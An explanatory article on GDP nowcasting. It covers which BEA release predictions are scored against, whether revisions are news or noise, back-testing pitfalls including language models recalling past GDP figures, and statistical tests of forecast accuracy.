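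The evidence on whether text helps nowcast GDP is discouraging so far. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, used language models to rate the Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes on five scales, such as how restrictive policy was and how large the risks to growth were. They added the ratings to a nowcasting model with eleven monthly indicators and tested it at the end of every month from 2012 to 2024, except for two pandemic quarters. The ratings did not improve the estimates by more than chance could explain, given the number of comparisons. They did not improve GDPNow, the New York Fed's nowcast or a survey of professional forecasters either. A likely reason is that Fed officials write their statements after looking at much the same data. The study is not a strong test of text in general, though, because its own GDP model did no better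 than a running average of past growth.

A language model tested on past quarters may remember the answer. To check for this, the researchers in the same study gave each model only a date and asked whether GDP growth in that quarter had been above 2 percent. Six of seven modern models did better than a model trained only on text from earlier years. The researchers could not tell whether this memory also improved the nowcasts, because the apparent gains were a few percent and, with so few quarters, the test could reliably detect only gains of about 9 percent or more.

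Live tests avoid the memory problem. For six months, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*) had four language models search the web and estimate 16 US indicators every hour until each official release. The models decided what to look up, so the procedure had no fixed list of indicators and no estimated weights. The best model, GPT-5, tied with the median of Bloomberg's survey of economists on a score that gives more weight to figures that move share prices. In simulated betting on GDP, several models were competitive with the regional Feds' nowcasts. Three checks found no sign that the models were simply copying published nowcasts.

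Six months include only about two quarterly GDP releases, which is very little evidence on GDP. The hourly estimates also began in the last week of the period in question. For GDP, the test therefore covered almost only backcasting, when most of the monthly reports were already public, and not the early weeks, when text should have its largest weight.

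## Which official figure the prediction is judged against

On 28 October 2026, the economist Joseph Brusuelas predicted third-quarter growth of 3.4 percent in *Market Minute* (2026), a commentary from the accounting firm RSM. BEA's first estimate, published the next morning, was also 3.4 percent. On 25 November BEA raised its estimate to 4.3 percent, which made the prediction 0.9 point too low.

BEA put GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5 percent in July and again in August, then at 2.2 percent on 30 September. Anyone scoring predictions therefore has to choose a target release, the one whose figure counts as the right answer.

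### Why BEA changed the two figures

BEA attributed the third-quarter revision mainly to investment and consumer spending. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) linked the stronger investment to software and the construction of AI data centres. The revision raised growth in purchases by households and firms, excluding inventories, from 4.9 to 5.8 percent. These purchases are about 86 percent of GDP, so they account for nearly 0.8 of the 0.9-point revision.

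GDPNow's last estimate of the same purchases was 4.7 percent, close to BEA's first figure but 1.1 points below its second, so most of the error in BEA's first figure was also in GDPNow's estimate.

The estimate of second-quarter growth stayed at 1.5 percent in August only because an upward revision to imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP, nearly cancelled out an upward revision to consumer spending. According to the technical notes in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), new results from the Quarterly Services Survey raised spending on hospitals and doctors by more than revised retail data lowered spending on goods. The import revision came mostly from June trade data and an adjustment for trade with Puerto Rico.

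The jump to 2.2 percent came a month later. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) attributes it mainly to investment, consumer spending and government spending. Growth in purchases by households and firms rose by 0.4 point, which explains only about half of the jump.

BEA published that estimate together with its annual update. BEA (2026) explained beforehand that each autumn it adds newly available source data, changes some of its methods and typically revises the past five years. A forecaster in July could perhaps have guessed that hospitals were busier than the early data implied, but predicting the effect of the annual update would have been much harder.

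The table shows successive estimates of GDP growth for five recent quarters, in percent at an annual rate. The last column comes from the chart of BEA data that Brown published on 25 November 2026.

| Quarter | First | Second | Third | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second, 2025 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second, 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
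| Third, 2026 | 3.4 | 4.3 | due 23 December | 4.3 |

BEA first reported that the economy shrank in early 2025, but its figures now show slight growth. It also revised away most of the growth it first reported for the fourth quarter of 2025. More than half of that revision came with the second estimate, when BEA (2026) lowered its figures for exports, consumer spending, government spending and investment. It lowered the export figure mainly because of updated data on what foreigners pay to use American intellectual property.

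### Who prefers which release

| Target | When it appears | Who has reason to use it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | About one month after the quarter | Traders; forecasters of the announcement | BEA has assumed some of the data |
| Second estimate | About two months | Traders on the day it comes out | Few forecasters aim at it earlier |
| Third estimate | About three months | Researchers who want a fixed target with fuller data | In September it includes the annual update |
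| Latest figure | Changes for years | Policymakers; economic historians | Scores change whenever BEA revises |
| Average of GDP and gross domestic income | Usually with the second estimate | Anyone interested in actual output | It is not available on the first release day |

Traders care about the figure that moves prices on a given morning. The Wall Street Journal's survey of forecasters labels its target "Real GDP (1st Reading)", and its median forecast for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.1 percent, according to Morningstar's *3Q GDP Growth Seen Higher* (2026).

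A betting contract on GDP growth must specify which official estimate will settle it. For the third quarter of 2026, a contract that paid out if growth exceeded 4 percent would have paid nothing if settled on the first estimate, but in full if settled on the second.

Policymakers want to know how fast the economy is growing. Brown suggested that the stronger third-quarter figure could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise interest rates. A central bank that judges its staff's estimates only against BEA's first release rewards them for predicting the errors in that release as well as actual growth. *Uncertain Kingdom* (Anesti, Galvão and Miranda-Agrippino, 2018), a study of British GDP, also distinguishes between policy institutions and market participants in this way.

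The Atlanta Fed scores GDPNow against the first estimate, which suits a model that imitates BEA's early methods. Academic studies often use a later figure. In *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, Garciga and Knotek (2017) used the third estimate as the "true" growth rate for 100 quarters from 1992 to 2016, citing earlier work by Peter Tulip. The third estimate is based on more complete data than the first and, unlike the latest figure, does not change after a forecast is scored. But BEA now issues each year's third estimate for the second quarter with the annual update, so it is not quite comparable with the third estimates for other quarters.

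### Gross domestic income as a check

Some economists think gross domestic income (GDI), the income-side counterpart of GDP, tracks output more closely than GDP does. Garciga and Knotek cite Jeremy Nalewaik, who has argued this, and other researchers who treat both as imperfect measures of output, which nobody observes directly.

That view leads to averaging the two. If GDP growth and GDI growth both equal true growth plus an error, and the errors are independent with the same variance V, then

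variance of the average's error = (V + V) / 4 = V / 2

Averaging GDP and GDI would make the typical error about 29 percent smaller if the errors in the two measures were independent and equally large. The real gain is probably lower because the errors are not fully independent. For example, BEA converts GDI to real terms with the GDP price index, so a mistake in prices affects both measures. BEA has published the average since July 2015, although economists could calculate it themselves before then.

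In three quarters from 2025 and 2026, BEA revised GDP growth toward its earlier GDI figure once and away from it twice. For the second quarter of 2026, BEA's August estimates were 1.5 percent for GDP growth and 2.2 percent for GDI growth, and a month later it raised GDP growth to 2.2 percent. For the third quarter of 2025, its initial estimates were 4.3 percent for GDP and 2.4 percent for GDI, an average of 3.4 percent, and a month later it raised GDP growth to 4.4 percent. For the first quarter of 2026, its August estimates were 2.1 percent for GDP and 1.2 percent for GDI, and the annual update raised GDP growth to 2.5 percent.

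GDI is also of little use to a backcaster, because it usually comes out after the first GDP estimate. Garciga and Knotek found that this delay also limited GDI's value for forecasting GDP. GDI is most useful later, for checking GDP estimates. For example, GDI growth of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 supports BEA's decision to raise its GDP figure, because much of the data behind GDI comes from sources other than those used for GDP.

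### News and noise

Whether it matters which release a forecaster targets depends on whether anyone can predict the revisions. Let a be BEA's first estimate and z a later figure for the same quarter. The revision is

r = z − a

Economists distinguish two accounts of r. In the first, BEA's figure was the best estimate possible with the information available on release day, and the revision reflects only information that arrived afterwards. The revision is then "news" and has no correlation with the first figure:

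z = a + r, with Cov(a, r) = 0

Therefore Var(z) = Var(a) + Var(r), so later figures vary more than first ones. BEA can produce this kind of revision when it fills in a missing month. If it uses the best available forecast for September, nobody can tell in advance whether the true figure will be higher or lower.

In the second account, the first figure is the later one plus a measurement error n, or "noise":

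a = z + n, with Cov(z, n) = 0

The revision removes the error, so r = −n and

Cov(a, r) = −Var(n)

When first figures contain noise, they vary more than later ones, and the revision is partly predictable. For example, a small survey may happen to sample fast-growing firms. An unusually high first figure is then likely to be partly luck, and BEA will probably lower it.

Suppose that later figures average 2 percent with a variance of 4, and that the noise has a variance of 1. The best prediction of the revision is

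expected r = −(1 / (4 + 1)) × (a − 2)

If BEA first reports 5 percent, the expected revision is −0.2 × 3 = −0.6 percentage points, so a forecaster should expect a later figure of 4.4 percent. If the revisions were pure news, the forecaster would expect 5 percent.

The usual test follows *News or Noise?* (1986), by the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro, and consists of two regressions across many past quarters:

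z = α + βa + error

a = γ + δz + error

If revisions are news, the first regression should give α = 0 and β = 1. If they are noise, the second should give γ = 0 and δ = 1. The data can reject both, because revisions may contain both news and noise. A stricter test of news adds other information that was public on the day of the first estimate, such as share prices, and checks whether it helps predict the revision.

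Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that nobody could have forecast the revisions to US output, and therefore that BEA had used its early information efficiently. But the revisions were large enough to make the early estimate a poor guide to the final figure. They calculated that if the early estimate showed no growth, one could be only 80 percent confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8 and +2.8 percent.

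Jon Faust, John Rogers and Jonathan Wright extended the test to the G7 countries in *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements* (2005). They found that US revisions were only very slightly predictable, but that for Italy, Japan and Britain, information available on the day of the first estimate accounted for about half of the variation in later revisions.

Recent American forecasts fit the finding for the United States. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (Santos, 2026) gives a consensus of 3.5 percent before the second estimate for the third quarter of 2026. Quartz reported a consensus of 1.5 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025. Forecasters therefore expected a revision of +0.1 point in both cases, but BEA revised growth by +0.9 and −0.7 points, respectively. They missed both revisions even though they had three or four more weeks of data than BEA had at the first estimate.

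### How large revisions usually are

BEA has found that real GDP growth is revised, up or down, by an average of about 0.5 percentage point between the first and second estimates, 0.6 between the first and third, and more than a full point between the first and the latest. Upward and downward revisions nearly cancel out over time, so the first estimate has not been consistently too high or too low.

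The five quarters in the earlier table are roughly in line with this. The average change was 0.4 point from the first estimate to the second and 0.8 point from the first to the November 2026 figure, although BEA has had little time to revise the two most recent quarters.

The day after the revision of November 2026, President Donald Trump called for an immediate investigation and alleged that the change was deliberate, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). The revision of 0.9 point was nearly twice the average, but if revisions follow a normal distribution with an average size of 0.5 point, one of at least 0.9 in either direction should happen in about one quarter in seven.

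### Adding the revision to the miss

Let b be a prediction of growth. Its error against the later figure has two parts:

z − b = (a − b) + (z − a)

The error against a revised figure is the miss on the first release plus the later revision. GDPNow's last estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.3 percent, and its error against the second estimate was 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 percentage point, nearly all of it from the revision. Its last estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 3.0 percent, and its error against the November 2026 figure was −1.6 − 1.2 = −2.8 points, so the miss was already large before BEA revised the first release.

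Across many quarters, squaring and averaging gives

average squared error = average squared miss + average squared revision + 2 × average of (miss × revision)

The last term is zero if the two parts are uncorrelated and average out to zero. This happens if BEA's first figure makes full use of everything the forecaster knew. The revision then adds the same amount to every forecaster's average squared error. Given enough quarters, forecasters should rank the same against either target, but the gaps between forecasters look smaller against the later one.

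The correlation is negative if the first figure contains errors that the forecaster did not share. Suppose BEA overstates retail sales and the forecaster, using card-payment data, does not. The first estimate comes out above the prediction, and BEA later revises it down toward the prediction, so the forecast looks less accurate on release day than it does a year later.

The first estimate's gap from the prediction can be positively correlated with its later revision if both BEA and the forecaster rely too much on past trends. When growth picks up, the first estimate would exceed the prediction, and the later figure would exceed the first estimate.

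The table shows how much this matters when the revision has a root-mean-square size of 1.2 points. It gives the root-mean-square errors against the later figure for two forecasters, one who typically misses the first release by 0.6 point and one who typically misses it by 0.3 point.

| Correlation between miss and revision | Miss of 0.6 | Miss of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 1.34 | 1.24 |
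| +0.5 | 1.59 | 1.37 |

With no correlation, the second forecaster, who is twice as accurate on release day, is only 8 percent more accurate about the later figure. With a correlation of −0.5, the second forecaster is slightly less accurate about the later figure, because part of the release-day accuracy comes from matching errors that BEA will correct. A trader should hire the second forecaster in every row, but a central bank should not if it has good evidence that the correlation is strongly negative.

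### Predicting both figures

A forecaster who believes that revisions are partly predictable can forecast each release separately. Anesti and colleagues built a dynamic factor model that does this for Britain. It treats the first four monthly estimates of the same quarter's growth as four different series:

k-th estimate = average + loadings × factors + remainder specific to the k-th estimate

The model uses the same factors to forecast the first and second estimates, so a new figure for industrial production can change both forecasts, by different amounts. Once the first estimate is out, subtracting it from the forecast of the second gives a forecast of the revision.

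They tested the model on more than 1,500 vintages of British data going back to 2006. Monthly indicators helped to predict the early revisions, but only those published up to about two months after the quarter ended. Production and labour-market data helped most, because figures for the quarter's last month came out too late for the statistical office to use in its first estimate. Predicting a revision from data published after the first estimate is compatible with the news account. The stronger evidence against that account is that the model's forecasts contained information about the latest figures that the office's own estimates did not.

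Their most striking case is the British "double-dip" recession of late 2011 and early 2012. Official figures initially showed a second recession soon after the financial crisis, but a major revision in 2013 erased it. With the data available in late 2011, the model never pointed to a recession. The results come from the years before Britain delayed its first estimate, when that estimate rested on about 44 percent of the survey data. The first revisions may have become harder to predict since the delay.

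*Horpedahl Puts U.S. Third-Quarter 2026 GDP Growth Near 3.2%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports two predictions by the economist Jeremy Horpedahl. For the first official estimate, he averaged GDPNow with the figure implied by Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events, and got 3.24 percent. For the eventual figure, he combined Kalshi with the Wall Street Journal survey and got 3.15 percent. In his comparison of 14 past quarters, Kalshi and the survey had the lowest average errors against the latest official figures.

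Horpedahl's two predictions differ by 0.09 point because he replaced GDPNow's 3.3 percent with the survey's median of 3.1, not because he forecast how BEA would revise its data. The survey's median implies that the Kalshi figure was about 3.2, so the replacement accounts for the whole gap. The survey's forecasters had been asked about the first reading too. Horpedahl's first prediction was 0.16 point too low, and his second was 1.15 points below BEA's November figure, which BEA will revise again.

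Scoring against the latest figure also means that a nowcast's measured error changes when BEA revises its estimate. BEA's figure for growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 1.6 percent until the third estimate in June raised it to 2.1, mainly because imports were lower than BEA had thought. The annual update then raised it to 2.5. In Horpedahl's comparison, made after that update, the St. Louis Fed's nowcast matched growth exactly. The same nowcast would have looked 0.9 point too high in early June and 0.4 too high in August.

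## How predictions are tested on past quarters

A new method has no public record of predictions like GDPNow's, which goes back to 2014. Its developers have to back-test it, which means running it on past quarters and comparing the results with BEA's figures. A back-test can easily make a method look more accurate than it would have been, because the developers have data that no forecaster had at the time.

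### Why today's data flatter a method

Suppose a developer downloads retail sales, construction spending and GDP today and uses them to "predict" growth in the third quarter of 2015. The download includes September's construction figure, which came out after BEA's first estimate. It also contains the revised figures for July and August instead of the ones forecasters had at the time. If the developer estimates the model's coefficients from the whole history, those coefficients partly reflect what happened after 2015.

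Revisions alone can matter a good deal. In the earlier example of how a model weights its data, the variance of GDP growth before any data arrived was 4. Suppose that an indicator's revised figures measure growth with a noise variance of 1, and its first-published figures with a noise variance of 2. Fitted to revised data, the model gives the indicator a weight of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and its typical error is √0.8, or 0.89 point. In live use it has to apply that weight to the noisier figures, and its average squared error becomes

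(1 − 0.8)² × 4 + 0.8² × 2 = 1.44

The typical error is then 1.20 points, so the back-test understated it by about 25%. A model fitted to first-published figures would have used a weight of 2/3 and had a typical error of 1.15 points.

### Published forecasts, stored vintages and revised data

| Test | Data the method uses | Later knowledge that can still leak in |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts published at the time | Whatever the forecaster had that day | None |
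| Real-time test | The vintage of each past date | Choice of method and indicators |
| Pseudo-real-time test | Today's figures, without those not yet published on each date | Revisions; choice of method and indicators |

Published forecasts are the safest evidence. GDPNow's are especially easy to interpret because the Atlanta Fed has a rule against changing the code mid-quarter, so a single method normally produces all the estimates for a quarter. For example, one set of changes took effect on 27 January 2023, the day after BEA's first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2022.

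The record still mixes older and newer versions of the model. Its first eleven quarters, from mid-2011 to early 2014, also come from before the model went live, so nobody outside the bank could check those forecasts at the time.

In a real-time test, the researcher takes each past date in turn and loads the vintage for it, meaning the data as they stood on that date. The researcher then estimates the coefficients from that vintage, fills in the missing months and predicts growth. ALFRED, a public archive run by the St. Louis Fed, stores successive vintages of many series, and the Philadelphia Fed keeps a similar public collection. Garciga and Knotek used both.

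A pseudo-real-time test copies the publication delays but uses revised data. It is much easier to run because the researcher needs only one download. In *Nowcast*, a guide to a software package for bridge equations, Coverdale warns that the package uses final data by default and that users must supply the vintages for a true real-time test. Some researchers also call tests on stored vintages "pseudo-real-time".

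The Atlanta Fed back-tested GDPNow on revised data for 2000–2013 and got a root-mean-square error of 1.15 percentage points. Its live forecasts from 2011 to mid-2025 had a similar error of 1.17 points, but this is weak evidence that revisions do not matter because the two periods overlap by only ten quarters.

Hindsight can also influence the choice of method, even when a test uses stored vintages. Arunkumar and colleagues chose their nowcasting model by its accuracy in 2006–2011 and began their test period in 2012. But they disclosed that they had already seen how two other ways of filling in missing months performed in the test period.

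### A test matched to the Federal Reserve's own forecasts

*Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset* (Faust and Wright, 2007) is a good example of a real-time test. It is an early version of the 2009 paper that the Atlanta Fed quotes. The Federal Reserve staff presented their forecast before each interest-rate meeting in a briefing document called the Greenbook. From 1979, they also saved their economic model's database on the day they published each Greenbook.

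Faust and Wright extracted 145 of these snapshots, from March 1980 to December 2000. Each contained between 47 and 80 usable series going back to 1960, with the values available that day. A statistical method run on a snapshot therefore used data of the same vintage as the staff's, so later data could not explain a difference in accuracy.

The staff could still know things that were not in the data, such as news of a dock strike or how BEA would treat a missing month. To measure this advantage, Faust and Wright added the staff's estimate of the current quarter to the data and ran the statistical methods from that starting point. If the staff were better only at estimating the current quarter, their lead in predicting later quarters should disappear, and for GDP growth it did.

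All the predictions were scored against the GDP figures available two quarters later, usually BEA's third estimate, because the staff were forecasting GDP as BEA defined it at the time. Much later figures would have reflected changes to that definition.

The design has limits. The list of series changed when the staff replaced their model in 1996, and a few snapshots are missing. The data end in 2000 because the Federal Reserve keeps its staff forecasts secret for at least five years. One of the ten statistical methods came from research published in 2007, which found that it forecast inflation well because it allowed for the volatile early 1980s, so a forecaster in 1980 could not have chosen it for that reason.

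Faust and Wright also describe a case in which revisions mattered less than expected. Ben Bernanke and Jean Boivin reported in 2003 that factor models predicted less accurately from real-time data on 78 series than from fully revised data on 215. Most of the gap seems to have come from the smaller number of series, because the models also did worse with revised data on the same 78.

### Language models that may know the answer

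Even when a test uses only stored vintages, a language model may reproduce growth rates from its training text, which includes news reports about past GDP releases. Its billions of parameters can store such figures, whereas a bridge equation has too few coefficients to store the growth rate of each past quarter. If a researcher gives the language model only the data available in July 2023 and asks about third-quarter growth, it may output 4.9 percent because that figure was in its training text.

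When a language model accurately predicts a past quarter's growth, it may have recalled the figure from its training text rather than worked it out. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which studies forecasts about individual companies, found that models often recall outcomes from years in their training text and decline to answer about later years. Testing a model only on events after its training text ends completely prevents such recall but leaves little data. A model whose training text ends in December 2024 could have been tested on only eight first estimates of US GDP by December 2026.

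Instructing a language model to ignore what it has learned does not work well. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found a 52 percent gap between simulated and real ignorance when models were given such instructions. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether language models' macroeconomic forecasts were sensitive to prompt details that should not matter. None of the modern models tested passed.

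Another remedy is to train models on text that stops at a known date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on text up to successive year-ends, so that each year's model can be used to forecast the next year. To measure the leak, the study compared this method with using the latest model for every year. In a test that predicted share returns from headlines, using the latest model raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65. That suggests a modest leak, but the models were small, and share prices are much harder to memorise than a headline GDP figure.

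Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether models remembered GDP results by giving them only dates, using similar models trained on text up to a known date as the baseline. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should give 0.5. A model whose text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, although it could not have known their results. Models can pick up general patterns about dates and periods that happen to match the results. The seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on all quarters from 2000 to 2024, but only the part of a score above what models with no memory of the results achieve is evidence of memory.

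A live test avoids these problems if it ends before the official estimate is released. Zhao and colleagues let a language model keep searching the web for five days after a release, and its estimates quickly settled on the official figure. A test on past quarters that allows web searches can therefore leak the answer even if the model's training text does not contain it.

### Averaging the misses

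With the predictions collected, the researcher needs a summary of the misses. Let m be BEA's first estimate minus the prediction, for n quarters. The two usual measures are

mean absolute error = (|m₁| + |m₂| + … + |mₙ|) / n

root-mean-square error = √((m₁² + m₂² + … + mₙ²) / n)

The table applies them to GDPNow's last estimate for each of ten quarters, as recorded in the St. Louis Fed's database.

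| Quarter | Last GDPNow estimate | First official estimate | Miss | Squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2022 | 3.5 | 2.9 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| First, 2023 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Second, 2023 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Third, 2023 | 5.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fourth, 2023 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| First, 2024 | 2.7 | 1.6 | −1.1 | 1.21 |
| Second, 2024 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Third, 2024 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
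| Fourth, 2024 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| First, 2025 | −2.7 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 5.76 |

The absolute misses add up to 5.7, so the mean absolute error is 0.57 point. The squared misses add up to 8.43, so the root-mean-square error is √0.843, or 0.92 point. Without the first quarter of 2025, when gold and medicines distorted the estimate, the two measures fall to 0.37 and 0.54. That quarter accounts for 42 percent of the absolute misses but 68 percent of the squared ones. A central bank that can tolerate small errors but not a large one should prefer the root-mean-square error.

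The result also depends on which prediction is tested. The Atlanta Fed published a gold-adjusted estimate of −1.5 percent for that quarter alongside the standard one. With the adjusted estimate, the measures for all ten quarters are 0.45 and 0.64. The standard estimate is fairer to use because the bank created the adjustment after the distortion appeared.

It is easy to score a nowcast against the wrong GDP release. *GDPNow estimate from Atlanta Fed*, a table posted online, lists growth in the first quarter of 2023 as 2.0 percent, which was BEA's third estimate, so GDPNow appears to have missed by 0.9 percentage point. BEA's first estimate was 1.1 percent, the same as GDPNow's last estimate, as the Atlanta Fed pointed out in a comment quoted in investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow initial estimate for Q2 growth at 1.7%* (2023).

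### Many predictions of one quarter

GDPNow produces dozens of estimates for each quarter, and only the last one is in the table. Economists call the study of successive predictions of the same outcome fixed-event evaluation. They usually group the predictions by the time left until the release, then calculate the average error for each group. This shows how accuracy changes as data arrive and avoids unfairly comparing one forecaster's July figure with another's October figure.

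*An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic* (Higgins and McTier, 2022) groups GDPNow's estimates by data release instead of by date. It uses the first estimate, made about 90 days before BEA's; the estimates after each of three manufacturing surveys and two consumer spending reports; and the last estimate. When the release calendar is disrupted, this works better than counting days. Thirty days before BEA's release is normally about the end of the quarter, but for the third quarter of 2025 it was 23 November, because the government shutdown delayed the release.

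The grouping can reveal faults that don't show up in the final errors. In the five quarters from early 2021, GDPNow's average error rose after the manufacturing surveys for the first two months of a quarter came out, although more data should have lowered it. The model's equation for state and local government spending still reflected the extreme movements of 2020. Higgins and McTier ran a version adjusted for the pandemic on the same five quarters, and it did not have this problem.

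Successive estimates for one quarter are not independent tests of a model. For the first quarter of 2025, the Atlanta Fed listed 38 estimates from the standard model. The first 11 were too high and the last 27 too low. Nearly all of the drop came from one trade report, so the 27 low estimates are closer to one piece of evidence than to 27.

If each quarter has k predictions and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of those errors is as informative as the average of

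k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Arunkumar and colleagues made 150 predictions, three for each of 50 quarters. If the correlation were 0.8, each quarter's three predictions would be worth 3 / 2.6 = 1.15 independent ones, and the whole test about 58. To allow for this, they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole quarters, which keeps the three predictions together.

### Benchmarks and the Diebold–Mariano test

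An average error of 0.9 point might be excellent in a turbulent decade and poor in a quiet one. Researchers therefore compare a method with a simple benchmark. The simplest is constant growth, which predicts the average of past quarters every time. Another is an autoregression, a regression of growth on its own past. Faust and Wright used four past quarters:

growthₜ = c + a₁ × growthₜ₋₁ + a₂ × growthₜ₋₂ + a₃ × growthₜ₋₃ + a₄ × growthₜ₋₄

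Simple benchmarks can be hard to beat. In Arunkumar and colleagues' test, with 2020 and 2021 excluded, the running average of past growth had a root-mean-square error of 1.27 points, compared with 1.43 for their bridge equation and 1.48 for their dynamic factor model.

The usual check on whether a difference in accuracy could be luck is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each quarter, the researcher subtracts one method's squared error from the other's to get a difference d. The test statistic is

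DM = average of d / estimated standard error of that average

If the two methods are equally accurate, DM should be close to zero, and values beyond about ±2 are unlikely. The test finds differences too often in small samples, so David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n)

and comparing it with Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. Here n is the number of predictions and h is the forecast horizon, equal to 1 if each quarter has one prediction made during or just after it.

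For example, the test can compare GDPNow with a rule that predicts 2 percent growth every quarter, using the ten quarters in the table. GDPNow's root-mean-square error is 0.92 points, a third lower than the rule's 1.37. The differences in squared error average 1.03 in GDPNow's favour, with a standard error of 0.77, so DM is 1.33. Multiplying by the correction, √0.9, lowers it to 1.26. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 24 percent of the time, so the test does not show that GDPNow is better. The third quarter of 2023 accounts for almost four fifths of GDPNow's advantage. GDPNow predicted 5.4 percent for that quarter, the rule predicted 2, and BEA announced 4.9.

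If its average advantage and variability stayed the same, GDPNow would need about 25 quarters to reach a DM statistic of 2 and about 50 to have an 80 percent chance of passing the test. Fifty quarters is more than twelve years, during which both the model and the economy change. Two good nowcasting models usually differ much less in accuracy than GDPNow and a fixed rule do, so telling them apart would take longer.

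Coverdale's back-test has the same problem. A bridge equation with four indicators had an error of 0.95 point, and a regression on the previous quarter's growth had an error of 1.75. These errors are in three-month growth and would be roughly four times as large at an annual rate. The test still gave a probability of 17 percent. A failed test is evidence only that the sample is too small or too erratic to separate the two methods, not that they are equally good.

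Running many tests causes the opposite problem. Arunkumar and colleagues compared nowcasts with and without text 26 times. If text never helped, about one of the 26 comparisons would pass at the 5 percent level by luck. The best modern model passed, at 4.7 percent, but its advantage was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### What to do with 2020

BEA's first estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2020 was −32.9 percent. GDPNow's last estimate was −32.1 percent, an ordinary miss of 0.8 point, while the rule of 2 percent growth would have missed by 34.9 points. Adding that quarter to the ten in the table lowers GDPNow's error from 67 percent of the rule's to 9 percent, but the corrected DM statistic also drops, from 1.26 to about 1.0. When one quarter provides nearly all the difference between the two sets of errors, the standard error grows with the average difference,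 so the statistic stays near 1 however large that difference is.

The pandemic also dominates Coverdale's test. The bridge equation predicted that output would fall 3.2 percent in the second quarter of 2020, but it fell 8.2 percent, largely because services collapsed and none of the four indicators measured them directly. The equation then underestimated the rebound by 2.8 points and predicted a fall for the fourth quarter, when output rose. If the test covered about 56 quarters, the 2020 errors make up roughly four fifths of its total squared error, and without them the typical error would be about 0.45 point instead of 0.95.

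Researchers can leave out the worst quarters, as Arunkumar and colleagues did with the second and third quarters of 2020, though they acknowledge that this understates forecast uncertainty. Their results still depended on the quarters around the pandemic. When they also dropped 2021, the eight language models that might have known the outcomes did worse than the model that could not have. When they dropped the rest of 2020 instead, none of the eight did worse. The results of a model trained on text up to 2011 shifted in the same way, so memory of the outcomes cannot explain the shift.

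Higgins and McTier instead reported errors separately for the periods before and after the start of the pandemic. This is more informative than a single average because a reader can decide which period the next quarter is likely to resemble. Their comparison of the adjusted GDPNow with the old one is less reliable, though, because some of the quarters it used were the ones that led the developers to change the model.

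### Scoring a range of outcomes

Some forecasters, such as the New York Fed with its 68 percent range, publish a range as well as a single figure. The simplest check is to count how often the official figure falls inside the range. Over only 40 quarters, an accurate 68 percent range could easily contain the official figure between 53 and 83 percent of the time by chance, so this check can detect only badly wrong ranges.

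Counting also gives no credit for narrow bands. A forecaster could publish an enormous band in two quarters out of three and a useless one in the third and still be right at about the stated rate. The interval score corrects this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the band:

score = width + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Here α is the stated probability of a miss, 0.32 for a 68 percent band, and a lower score is better. In the New York Fed's reconstruction of the second quarter of 2020, the final estimate was −36.6 percent and the band was 2.8 points wide. If the band was symmetrical, its upper end was −35.2 percent, 2.3 points below BEA's figure of −32.9 percent, and its score was 2.8 + 6.25 × 2.3 = 17.2. A band four times as wide would have contained BEA's figure and scored 11.2, but it would score 8.4 points worse in every quarter in which the narrow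 band contained the figure.

Betting markets offer another way to score predictions. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, a trader bet one dollar every hour on the range of GDP growth that contained a model's latest estimate. If the market put the probability of that range at 25 percent, the dollar bought four shares, which paid four dollars in total if growth fell in that range and nothing otherwise. This method rewards estimates that are right when other traders are wrong. The stake did not depend on the model's stated uncertainty, so the bets do not test whether that uncertainty was reasonable.

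## How accurate the predictions have been

GDPNow's estimate on the day before BEA publishes its first figure is usually within a percentage point of that figure. The Atlanta Fed puts the mean absolute error of the model's last estimates at 0.77 percentage point over the 56 quarters from mid-2011 to mid-2025. Predictions made earlier are much less accurate. Between 1992 and 2001, professional forecasters had a root-mean-square error of about 2.2 points a year ahead and 1.9 points during the quarter itself, compared with 1.17 points for GDPNow's last estimates.

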